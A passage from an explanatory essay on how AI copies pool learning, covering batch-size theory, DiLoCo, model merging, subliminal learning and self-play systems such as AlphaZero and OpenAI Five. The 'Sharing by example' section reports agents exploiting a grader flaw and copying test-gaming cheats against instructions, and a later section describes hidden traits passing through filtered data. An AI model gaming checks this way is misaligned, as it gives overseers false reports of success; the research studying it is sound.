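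The hardware stayed fixed, so the eightfold cut in updates shortened training only from 11.9 hours to 8.4, by keeping the same machines busier. At 2,048 problems, the time rose to 14.7 hours. The benefit also depended on raising the step size along with the batch. Doubling the batch alone increased the number of attempts the model needed by 67%.

### Long tasks and biased shortcuts

Longer tasks can make the gradient much noisier. Suppose a model takes *H* actions and then receives one reward between 0 and 1. The simplest update makes all *H* actions more likely in proportion to the reward, including any that did harm. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, show that the noise scale is at most *CH*/|*g*|² − 1, where *g* is the true gradient and *C* limits how much any single action can contribute. As long as the gradient doesn't shrink for longer tasks, this upper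 bound grows in proportion to task length. A task twice as long may therefore need a batch twice as large, though the bound doesn't prove that it does.

Developers can reduce the noise with a critic, a second network that estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends. The critic does the same job as the table of winning chances in the tic-tac-toe program. But its estimates contain errors, which can shift the average gradient away from the true direction. Adding copies reduces the noise but doesn't correct this shift, because every copy uses the same critic.

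Wei and colleagues compared training with and without a critic in more than 1,200 runs. One of the tasks was to control a simulated pendulum. When each attempt lasted 5 actions, the critic-free method overtook the version that relied most on its critic at a batch of 4 attempts, and stayed ahead with larger ones. It needed batches of 256 attempts to do this when each attempt lasted 25 actions, and about 65,000 when each lasted 200. A developer with many copies can therefore drop the critic, which is a biased shortcut, and rely on actual results, but this takes far more practice.

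### How much one reward can teach

A pass-or-fail reward contains little information, however well the learner uses it. Information theory measures information by how surprising an outcome is: an outcome with probability *q* carries log<sub>2</sub>(1/*q*) bits. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, its result carries on average

*p* log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1/(1 − *p*)) bits.

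A pass-or-fail result carries at most 1 bit of information on average, and it reaches that maximum when the success rate is 0.5. At a success rate of 0.01, each success carries 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure carries only about 0.014 bits, so the average is 0.08 bits. The average is the same at a success rate of 0.99, where failures are rare instead. A model that always fails or always succeeds learns nothing from the result.

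At a success rate of 0.01, showing the model the right answer would give it 6.6 bits every time, about 80 times as much as trial and error. The gap exists because there are many possible answers. If there were only two, finding out that one was wrong would reveal the other, so trial and error would teach the model as much as showing it the answer.

Rare success also makes gradients noisy. In the simplest case, one weight sets the probability *p* of success, a success contributes 1 − *p* to the gradient, and a failure contributes nothing. The mean is then *p*(1 − *p*) and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)³, so the noise scale is (1 − *p*)/*p*. This is 1 at a success rate of one half, 99 at one in a hundred, and 9,999 at one in ten thousand. By the earlier formula, 10,000 copies that make one attempt each would progress about 5,000 times as far per step as a single copy on the hardest of these tasks,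 but only twice as far on the easiest. Real tasks involve many weights and decisions, so their noise scales are far larger, but the simple case still illustrates that extra copies help most where success is rare, because a single attempt there yields so little progress.

### Ord, Patel and the replies

The philosopher Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, October 2025) applies this kind of accounting to the most advanced language models. Pretraining gives a model the right answer at every token. Each answer provides at most about 16 bits early on, and about 3 bits for most of training, once the model can guess much of what comes next. In reinforcement learning, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it receives a single bit. Ord thought a million tokens was a reasonable guess for the longest tasks. He concluded that switching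 to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel added that the success rate matters as well as the length of each attempt. A model that guesses at random among 100,000 tokens gets about 0.0002 bits per guess from a pass-or-fail reward, compared with nearly 17 bits if it is shown the right token. Patel argued that pretraining therefore has to raise the success rate before reinforcement learning can do much.

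Ord acknowledged that these are upper limits and that a model may learn less. Rewards for partial success could raise the limit, and one bit of information about whether a task succeeded may be worth more than one bit about the wording of a hasty online comment. Ord's best guess was that reinforcement learning still produces great depth in the skills it targets, but less breadth than pretraining.

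*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that replies to both writers, builds on the point about value. Reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, and pretraining can't. The post suggests an explanation, which it labels speculative, that most of the many bits in pretraining concern irrelevant details of text, whereas every bit of reward concerns the task. It also agrees with Patel that reinforcement learning needs a strong model to start from, because a few bits can adjust a model that is already close to succeeding but can't teach it a language from nothing.

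In the experiment by Li and colleagues, rewards from 122,880 attempts were enough to bring the model to its target of 77% on competition problems. If each attempt was simply marked right or wrong, those rewards held at most 15 kilobytes of information in total, and at most 8,192 bits per update. Sending a full set of changes to 30 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes 480 billion bits. This is an extreme case of the gap between bits sent and bits learned that undermines Hinton's comparison.

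One of the post's arguments is weaker. It points out that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, although imitation provides a training signal at every token. But the model wrote those tokens, so the only outside information in them is which attempts passed, and reinforcement learning has that too. The comparison therefore shows that the method of using a reward matters, but not that a few well-aimed bits beat a large number of new ones.

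In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also estimated the effect of this inefficiency. He found that a developer has to use 10,000 times as much computation for reinforcement learning to get the same gain as from using 100 times as much to answer questions. The estimate comes from OpenAI's published charts, mostly of scores on one mathematics competition. A commenter on the essay's online version, *How well does RL scale*, objected that reinforcement learning still raises the level a model can reach with unlimited time to think. Ord agreed that it lets models make good use of longer reasoning, but replied that developers then have to pay for that reasoning every time the model is used.

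Another reader pointed out that low information per token can't explain diminishing returns unless it keeps falling during training. If reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less efficient, a developer would need 10,000 times more computation at every level of skill, but each further tenfold increase would still bring the same gain. Information per token could keep falling if attempts get longer. If the length of each attempt grows in proportion to the number already made, 100 times the computation allows only ten times as many attempts.

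### Why equal opponents help

Self-play deals with one part of this problem, the success rate, by keeping the two sides evenly matched, so each result stays close to the 1-bit maximum. A beginner who beats a champion once in 1,000 games gets about 0.011 bits per game, and needs nearly 90 games to get as much information as one even game could supply. A learner who wins nine games in ten gets 0.47 bits per game.

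Outside games, a developer has to find problems of the right difficulty. Li and colleagues did this with a sampler that favoured problems the model solved about half the time. Their training method compares the model's eight attempts at each problem with one another, so the model learns nothing from a problem when all eight get the same result. This happens less than 1% of the time at a success rate of 0.5, but 92% of the time at 0.01, where nearly all the computation is wasted.

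Evenly matched players don't always learn from playing each other. If they settle a game by tossing a coin, the result carries a full bit of information, but none of it is about how to play. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, so the result carries no information and they can't learn any more from self-play. Even in a well-matched game of Go, the result gives at most about one bit for hundreds of moves. AlphaZero got more out of each game by searching ahead at every position and training its network to imitate the search's move choices as well as predict the winner.

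## Experiments on pooling what separate copies learn

Copies in different buildings, or on different jobs, can't easily average their gradients at every step, so they have to work alone for longer and their weights drift apart. Researchers have been testing since at least 2016 how far the weights can drift before averaging them stops working.

### Phones and robot arms

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) introduced federated averaging, which trains one model on data that stays on many people's devices. In each round, a server sends the current model to a fraction of the devices. Each device trains its copy for several steps on its own data and sends it back, and the server averages the returned copies.

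The researchers also ran a small test of when averaging works, in which they trained two networks separately and then averaged their weights. When both networks had started from the same random weights, the average had a much lower loss than either network alone. Averaging did not give this improvement when the networks had started from different random weights, and the researchers warned that it can in general produce "an arbitrarily bad model".

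*Collective Robot Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Asynchronous Guided Policy Search* (2016) tested another way to pool learning, with several robots that learned to open doors. Each robot practised and improved its own policy, the network that turns what it senses into movements, while the system trained a single global policy on all the robots' latest attempts. This greatly shortened the total training time. Because the robots shared records of experience, it didn't matter whether their weights could be averaged. However, they were all learning the same skill.

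### How DiLoCo works

In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted federated averaging to language models. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication training, and the method suits groups of chips with slow links between them. Each round has four steps:

1. Every copy starts with the same weights, *w*.
2. Each copy takes *H* ordinary training steps on its own data, with no contact with the others. Copy *k* ends at *w<sub>k</sub>*.
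3. Each copy sends its displacement, *d<sub>k</sub>* = *w* − *w<sub>k</sub>*, and the system averages these to get *d*.
4. An outer optimiser treats *d* as if it were a gradient and uses it to update *w*. Every copy loads the new weights.

Suppose two copies of the one-weight model start a round with the weight at 1. After 30 steps alone, one has reached 1.8 and the other 1.4. The average increase is 0.6, so plain averaging would set the shared weight to 1.6. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also has momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. If those rounds also raised the weight, the new shared weight will be above 1.6. Douillard and colleagues found that this optimiser produced much better models than plain averaging.

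In the main test, eight copies did as well as fully synchronised training while communicating 500 times less. The 2-terabyte model in the earlier example spent 93 days on exchanges, and a 500-fold cut would reduce that to about four and a half hours.

Long rounds can cause trouble when the copies' data differ. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight. One copy only sees input 2 with right answer 6, and another only sees input 1 with right answer 6. A weight of 3.6 gives the smallest total squared error, 7.2, and copies that average their gradients at every step will find it. But if each copy trains alone until its own error is zero, their weights end up at 3 and 6. The average is 4.5, which gives a total squared error of 11.25. More rounds don't help, because the copies go back to 3 and 6 every time.

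DiLoCo experiments mostly avoid this problem because the copies read different samples of the same kind of text. Douillard and colleagues reported that the method works well when the copies' data differ, but every copy in their experiments was learning to predict the next token. These results can't establish that an operator could average a copy that has spent a month on tax returns with one that has spent it debugging software.

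### Training that doesn't wait

The original DiLoCo still makes every copy wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, published by a Google team in April 2026, removes the wait. It divides the weights into 24 fragments. At each step, a central program collects one fragment from whichever copies are ready, combines the versions and sends the result back, while the copies keep training. A copy has more influence if it has processed more data since the last exchange, and twice the data in the same number of steps gives it four times the influence.

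The team tested this by training a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens while simulating hardware failures. They assumed 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, or about one failure every 26 seconds. With eight separate copies, the system used 88% of its capacity for useful work. Standard training used 58%, even when it could continue on the chips that still worked. The two methods produced about equally good models, with average scores of 69.8 and 69.7 on a set of text tests, and the new method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The team simulated the failures of a million chips on thousands of real ones, so the efficiency figures are projections.

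Another of the team's experiments mixed fast and slow chips. When the central program combined fragments as soon as a single copy was ready, the average score on image tests was 25.7. Waiting briefly for more copies to report raised the score to 37.0, about the same as waiting for all of them.

Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues (*LACCO*, 2026) hide the delay in a different way. Each copy keeps two sets of weights and trains one while the updates for the other are in transit. In tests with up to 16 copies and half a billion weights, their method beat other ways of overlapping communication with training. They explicitly assume that all copies draw on the same data.

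Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) report a much less favourable result in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* They trained a small chatbot with 550 million weights, using eight copies that synchronised every 100 steps during pretraining. Pretraining looked stable, but the model learned very little from the later stages that teach it to hold a conversation and answer questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, it scored 24.7%, no better than guessing. The same model with standard training scored 33.0%. Switching to standard training after pretraining didn't help.

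Acker and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo irreversibly damaged the model's internal representations, but their evidence for "irreversibly" is thin. The DiLoCo model had a clearly higher loss at the end of pretraining, so it may have been a weaker model that needed more training to beat chance. They also took their settings from earlier research instead of tuning them for this model. The Decoupled DiLoCo team, whose models had up to 9 billion weights, reported no harm to later training. Still, a developer who checks only the pretraining loss could miss this kind of problem.

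### More copies, lower quality

DiLoCo usually produces a worse model when more copies divide the same amount of data. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) ask how much of this known problem depends on the inner optimiser, the rule each copy uses for its own steps. In October they reported tests with 8 to 96 copies that synchronised every 30 steps. The table gives their results for a model with 512 million weights, trained on about 10 billion tokens in total.

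| Inner optimiser | Loss with standard training | Loss with 96 copies | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPlus | 2.610 | 2.663 | 2% |
| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.676 | 4% |
| Muon | 2.586 | 2.787 | 8% |
| AdamW | 2.646 | 2.958 | 12% |

For AdamW, the increase means the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token falls from about 7.1% to 5.2%. With SPlus, it falls only from 7.4% to 7.0%. But SPlus looks best partly because its starting point is weaker. With 96 copies, SPlus has a loss about 4% higher than the best standard run in the table, which used SOAP.

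Drift between the copies during their 30 steps alone seems to account for only a small part of the decline. When Belilovsky and colleagues averaged the copies of a smaller model after every step, which leaves no time for drift, most of the decline remained. With AdamW and 64 copies, the loss was 3.157, compared with 2.880 for standard training and 3.208 when the copies worked alone for 30 steps.

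This happens because each copy transforms its gradient before the copies average their updates. AdamW divides each slope by a running estimate of how large that slope usually is. In an exaggerated case, two copies calculate slopes of 10 and −1 for the same weight. Averaging these first would give 4.5 and lower the weight. But if the first copy divides by 10 and the second by 1, they send 1 and −1, which cancel out. SOAP and SPlus do better because they spread the noise in each copy's update more evenly over all directions, so no single direction stays very noisy after averaging.

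Small batches make this worse. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), Horoi, Thérien and colleagues trained up to 128 copies while keeping the total batch at about 524,000 tokens. With 128 copies, each trained on roughly 4,100 tokens per step, or two passages of text, far below the critical batch size. Going from 8 copies to 128 raised the loss from 2.950 to 3.355. Keeping 8 copies but letting them train separately for 240 steps instead of 30 raised it only to 3.008. At least over this range, the number of copies affected the loss much more than how long they trained separately.

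The experiments hold the total amount of data fixed, so they measure what developers lose by averaging the copies occasionally instead of constantly. They don't show that 96 copies learn less than one. Measuring what the copies gain from each other requires a comparison with one copy that trains alone on its share of the data. For the 512-million-weight model, that share is about 107 million tokens, or a fifth of a token per weight, compared with 20 tokens per weight in the full run. A model with so little training would be far worse than any in the table.

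### Why a common ancestor matters

Horoi and colleagues point out that DiLoCo is a repeated form of model merging, in which a developer trains several specialists from one base model and combines their weights. The usual formula, known as task arithmetic, adds up what each specialist changed:

*w*<sub>merged</sub> = *w*<sub>0</sub> + λ[(*w*<sub>1</sub> − *w*<sub>0</sub>) + … + (*w<sub>n</sub>* − *w*<sub>0</sub>)]

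Here *w*<sub>0</sub> is the base model and λ sets how strongly to apply the changes. With λ = 1/*n*, the result is the plain average. A round of DiLoCo without momentum does the same calculation, using the shared weights at the start of the round as the base.

Averaging works for models with a common ancestor because they tend to stay in the same valley of the loss. If that valley is bowl-shaped, the loss at the midpoint between two models can't be higher than the average of their losses, and it can be lower than both if they lie on opposite sides of the bottom. If the models are in different valleys, the midpoint may be on the ridge between them, as with the two-unit networks that averaged to zero.

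Copies with a common ancestor can still learn conflicting updates. *SMAT* (2026) notes that the specialists' updates can overlap, and that one may raise a weight that another lowers. Horoi and colleagues tried replacing DiLoCo's plain average with each of five methods designed to reduce such conflicts. Methods that drop part of each update didn't help. The best method took the average update for each layer, in which a few directions of change are much stronger than the rest, and set the strength of every direction to the mean. With 128 copies, a version of this method with momentum had a loss 9.7% higher than standard training, compared with 16.5% higher for ordinary DiLoCo. Weakening only the strongest directions gave nearly all of the benefit.

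### Combining specialists

Model merging is closer than DiLoCo to the case of copies with different jobs, because each specialist trains on its own kind of data. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an approach called BTM, in which developers copy one pretrained model into several branches and train each on different data or tasks. Combining such branches has had mixed results.

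The *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025) describes one success with a small language model. Late in pretraining, the developers split the model into four branches, trained each on different data for a few hundred steps, and averaged the weights. On four of five tests in the report, the average beat the best branch by between 0.05 and 0.54 points. On the fifth, it scored 1.65 points lower. This is an easy case because the developers took small steps to keep the branches close together.

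*Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026) reports a stronger result for models that search medical literature. The researchers divided about 1.4 million training pairs among four specialist models, then merged the models. With each of four base models, the merged model beat a single model trained on all the data using about the same total computation. The researchers suggest that joint training averages away or overwrites what is specific to each field. But they used identical training settings for both approaches, and settings that suit a short run may not suit one with four times the data.

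*Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) finds the opposite for customer support. Merged specialists did worse than one model trained on all the tasks together, and merging four specialists instead of three didn't raise the average score. The results may differ because the medical specialists all had the same job, finding relevant documents, while the support specialists had different ones. Averaging a single specialist with its own base model was more useful. It recovered some of the skill the specialist had lost on other tasks, and for models with at least 4 billion weights, it lowered the score on the specialist's own task by at most 2.6 points.

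Better merging methods can narrow the gap. In *Orthogonal Yet Coupled* (2026), three specialists in understanding images averaged 62.07% on their tests, and the model merged from them scored 61.84%. The base model had scored 60.32%, so merging kept about 87% of the improvement, though that improvement was only 1.75 percentage points. The same method still helped with five language specialists. Developers can also prepare specialists for merging while training them. The SMAT method randomly rescales and removes parts of a specialist's update and adds noise to imitate the other specialists, which adds less than 2% to training time.

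In these experiments, researchers combined a few specialists whose tasks they had chosen and already had tests for. A company with thousands of working copies would often not know which skills each copy had gained, let alone which ones a merge had damaged.

### A fleet that learns one job

Pooling records avoids conflicting weights, but someone must be able to tell which experiences are worth learning from. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes the largest recent test, with up to 96 robots. The robots started with a policy trained on human demonstrations and corrections. They then practised without further demonstrations, while human operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene.

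The system keeps the successful attempts as examples to imitate. When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the failure. It then searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for the stretches that most resemble this moment, typically ten, and trains on them more often. When one robot fumbles with a box, the shared policy can therefore learn more from what another robot did right in the same position. The system then sends the updated policy to all the robots.

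On a phone-packaging task with several stages, 96 robots raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%, cutting failures from 25 to 2 per 120 trials. The researchers ran these trials on two robots that had not collected any of the data. Final success rates on all five tasks were between 93.3% and 99.2%. During the 96-robot run, a robot or its software failed every 22 minutes on average, but these failures took up only 1.3% of total robot time.

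Each robot practised for the same length of time whatever the size of the fleet, and larger fleets generally ended up with better policies. This is fairly direct evidence that pooling lets a group learn more in the same wall-clock time. But every robot in a fleet did the same task in a similar set-up, so the experiment doesn't show whether a robot that packs phones would learn anything from one that folds shirts. People also had to judge every attempt, and that work grows with the fleet.

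### Traits that travel in unrelated data

Distillation can pass on more than the developer intended. Cloud and colleagues reported a case of this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, and train a student on the rest. The student starts from the same base model and never sees the instruction, yet it becomes more likely to choose the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

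Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the student and teacher starting from the same weights. In simplified form, suppose the student has weights *w* and the teacher has *w* + δ, where δ is a small change that includes the love of cats. On any set of inputs, their outputs differ by about *J*δ, where *J* is the matrix of how much each output changes with each weight. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by η*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*δ, where η is the learning rate. The dot product of this movement and δ is η|*J*δ|², which can't be negative. So the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the inputs are about. This isn't guaranteed for a student with unrelated weights.

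An extreme version of the effect can transfer a real skill. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) tested this in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. A student trained only on a teacher's responses to random noise learned to recognise digits, as long as both had started from the same weights. When several teachers taught one student together, their effects cancelled out, which is discouraging for pooling many copies this way.

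In language models, changes in training or prompting can weaken or remove the effect. Nief and colleagues mostly trained adapters, and found that the effect depended on the adapter's size and disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, up from 9% before training, when the conversation opened with the same standard instruction as in training. With no opening instruction, it mentioned them in 13%.

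Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree with part of this. They got the effect while training all the weights of a small model, and found that a shared starting point makes a great difference but isn't strictly necessary. When teacher and student were the same model from the Pythia family, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the probability that these students named the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of training data differed, the share was 19% and the typical rise was 0.8 points. A little of the preference also passed between models of different designs.

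Some of the signal is simply that the biased teacher uses certain numbers more often than an unbiased one. Tang and colleagues generated random lists that matched only these frequencies, and the lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in the Pythia model family and 5% to 36% in the OLMo family.

A fondness for an animal is much simpler than competence at a job, so the experiments are better evidence of a risk than of a way for deployed copies to share skills. A developer who trains new copies on an old copy's harmless-looking output may pass on quirks that no filter on the content would catch.

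### Sharing by example

Running copies can also learn by reading each other's work. An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a code editor, can look up what other agents on its team did and copy it. Sharing is immediate because no weights have to change, but bad habits can spread just as fast as useful ones.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents that worked together on 71 open problems. They correctly solved 37 in the first 57 minutes. One agent then found a flaw in the program that graded the answers, and a way to exploit it spread through the group's shared library. Within 27 minutes, the agents had used it to get the remaining 34 problems marked as solved.

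That was a single run. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied the same kind of spread in 17 controlled experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could fail the test or report that it was faulty.

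Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats in one experiment, 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated. These agents may have been learning how to pass as much as what was acceptable, since the cheat was the only example of code that passed.

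Models responded very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another team's experiments in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so how models compare may depend on the set-up.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

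The lesson didn't last long, though. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation, at 70% against 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Agents mostly lose what they pick up by reading once the text is gone, unless a developer later trains on that text, as some do with their users' conversations. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat in a training set would have lasting effects.

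All of Vaid's agents did the same kind of work, and the faulty test made cheating the only way to pass. The 94% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a bad habit would spread from, say, an agent that writes code to one that handles invoices. The experiments do show that timing matters when one copy tries to correct another. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied the cheat when it had no label, but 82% copied it when the record already marked it as accepted.

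## Experiments in games: how self-play fits years of practice into hours

Games avoid many of the difficulties of pooling, because every copy does the same job and the rules score every attempt automatically. TD-Gammon, an IBM program from the early 1990s, taught itself backgammon by self-play and came close to the level of the best human players. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from only the rules and games against itself. According to Plaat, it took 36 hours to surpass the original AlphaGo, which had beaten the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 the year before.

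### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its neural network proposes moves, a search improves on them, and the network then trains on the search results and the outcome of each game.

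The network takes a position *s* and produces two outputs:

(**p**, *v*) = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*)

θ stands for the weights, **p** lists a probability for each possible move, and *v* is an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined, and the network estimates the result from there. The search favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good estimates so far, and that it has rarely tried. The most promising moves end up with the most visits. Each move's share of the visits gives a second list of probabilities, **π**, and the program picks its move at random according to those probabilities. It does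 this for both players.

The list **π** is usually better than **p** because it comes from a search that looks ahead. For example, **p** may favor capturing a pawn, but the search can find that the capture loses the queen two moves later. The program can look ahead this way because the rules determine exactly which position each move leads to.

When the game ends, the rules give the result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Every position from the game then becomes a training example with two targets, **π** and *z*. Training reduces the loss

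*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ<sub>*a*</sub> π<sub>*a*</sub> log *p<sub>a</sub>* + *c*‖θ‖²

The squared term is the error in the predicted result. The sum runs over all moves *a* and is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. The last term slightly penalises large weights to discourage the network from memorising particular games.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The search runs 80, 640 and 80 simulations on them, so **π** is 10%, 80% and 10%. The middle term of the loss is then 1.19, and it would fall to 0.64 if the network's probabilities matched **π**. If the network also estimated the result at 0.5 and the player won, the squared error adds 0.25. A gradient step makes the network rate the second move higher in similar positions, so the next search runs more of its simulations on good moves and can look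 further ahead. This gives the network still better targets.

AlphaGo Zero replaced the network that played its training games only after a new one had beaten it in 55% of test games. AlphaZero dropped this check and always plays with its latest weights.

### Five thousand years of chess

For AlphaZero's chess training, DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate self-play games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Training took 700,000 steps, each on 4,096 positions. In test games at one second per move, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after 4 hours. The full run took 9 hours and 44 million games.

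The trained program then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. Stockfish had only 1 gigabyte of memory for storing positions and a fixed minute for each move, which may have held it back. But AlphaZero also won a 1,000-game match, with 155 wins and 6 losses, according to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019).

If a human game takes an hour, 44 million games are 44 million hours of experience, or about 5,000 years of play without a break. Dividing by 9 hours gives a compression factor of 4.9 million. (With ten-minute games it would be about 800,000.)

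Both fast play and parallel play contributed to this. AlphaZero took about 40 milliseconds per move in training, so a game of 80 moves, counting both sides, lasted 3.2 seconds, about 1,100 times faster than an hour-long game. To finish 44 million such games in 9 hours, about 4,300 had to run at once, which is close to the number of chips. This still took substantial computing, since a single chip would have needed more than five years to generate the games.

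*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes a much cheaper run, by the open-source program KataGo. It used fewer than 30 graphics processors (GPUs).

| Program and game | Training games | Training time | Compression factor at one hour per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4.9 million |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 2 million |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 620,000 |
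| KataGo, Go | 4.2 million | 19 days | 9,200 |

Better training methods can make up for a lot of missing practice. KataGo's compression factor was about a seventieth of AlphaZero's in Go, but the second-smallest of the four networks in its run already played like a strong professional.

These programs also get much of their strength from searching through possible moves during the game. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) gives AlphaGo Zero's rating as 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, while top human professionals are rated about 3,600 to 3,800. By the usual rating formula, the network alone would win about 2% of its games against a professional rated 3,700, and with search it would lose about one in 5,000. A machine that receives a copy of the weights will therefore play worse than the best humans unless it also has time to search.

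### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only part of the map. OpenAI Five, a system built for Dota 2, made about 20,000 decisions per game without searching ahead.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which copies of one network with 159 million weights controlled a team's five heroes. Some machines ran the games, others chose the actions, and a central pool of GPUs calculated gradients from the records of play. At its peak, the pool had 1,536 GPUs, which averaged their gradients at every gradient step, for a total batch of 2.9 million time steps of play. Every 32 gradient steps, the pool sent new weights to the copies that were playing. The latest version played against itself in 80% of games and against older versions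 in the rest.

A single win or loss after 20,000 decisions would have been a very sparse reward, so the OpenAI Five team used its knowledge of the game to add smaller rewards for things like collecting resources. The team found these rewards important for successful training. OpenAI Five therefore had more human guidance than AlphaZero, which learned only from results and its own search.

OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, spread over ten months because of restarts and abandoned changes. On 13 April 2019, it became the first AI system to defeat the world champions in an esport, beating Team OG 2–0 in a best-of-three match.

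Its training games ran at about half normal speed. This let the machines run slightly more than twice as many games at once, which gave a little more practice in total. A 45-minute game took about 90 minutes, so the compression came entirely from parallel play.

The system processed about 1 million time steps a second. A team playing at normal speed produces 7.5, so the compression factor was about 1,000,000/7.5, or 133,000, which is about a year of practice every four minutes. With games running at half speed, roughly 270,000 teams had to be playing at any moment. The system was at times only about a third of its full size, so the total practice over the 180 days was between roughly 22,000 and 66,000 years. Over the full ten months, the compression factor is at most about 80,000.

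Only about 2,900 games of 90 minutes fit into 180 days if they are played one after another. A person who plays eight games a day gets through that many in a year. OpenAI Five therefore had no more chances than a keen amateur to play a full game, learn from the result and try again, but it learned from a vast number of games each time.

### Large batches and old data

The team also tested how much the parallel play helped by doing smaller runs of about a week each and counting how many versions of the weights it took to reach a given level of skill.

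Making the batch eight times larger, from 123,000 time steps to 983,000, made learning about 2.5 times faster. The larger batch therefore needed about 3.2 times as much play to reach the same level. On the trade-off curve from the noise-scale theory, this corresponds to a critical batch size of about 270,000 time steps, compared with the lower bound of more than 10 million that McCandlish and colleagues reported for Dota. The week-long runs covered only early training, when noise scales are usually smallest, and the benefit of large batches seemed to grow with skill. The researchers also didn't tune the step size for each batch size, which may have slowed learning with the larger batches.

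Another test measured how the age of the data affected learning. Early in the project, the playing machines sent their records only after a whole game. By then the records were hours old, and the gradients from them were "often useless or destructive". A record shows what worked for the version that played, and the current version may play quite differently. Even a delay of about eight versions, only a few minutes in a run of months, slowed learning significantly. In the final system, the machines sent records about once a minute, after every 34 seconds of game time, and fetched new weights about as often.

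This need for fresh data limits parallel practice in a way the DiLoCo experiments don't capture, because their copies train on fixed text. A web page is as useful after 500 training steps as before, but a record of a game the model played gets less relevant as the model improves.

The researchers also found that using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and that using it eight times could prevent the system from becoming competent at all. They measured speed in updates, so a run that used its data twice and needed twice as many updates still had to play just as many games. Reusing data two or three times therefore saved little or no practice. AlphaZero also reused little data. It trained on 2.9 billion positions, and its 44 million games would contain about 3.5 billion positions at 80 moves each.

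### How much practice people need

A person who practises 40 hours a week for ten years accumulates about 21,000 hours. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after roughly 19 million games, which is about 900 times as many hours if each game lasts an hour. OpenAI Five practised for more than 9,000 times as long as the person, even on the low estimate of 22,000 years. Both systems still finished far sooner because they compressed practice time by factors larger than these ratios.

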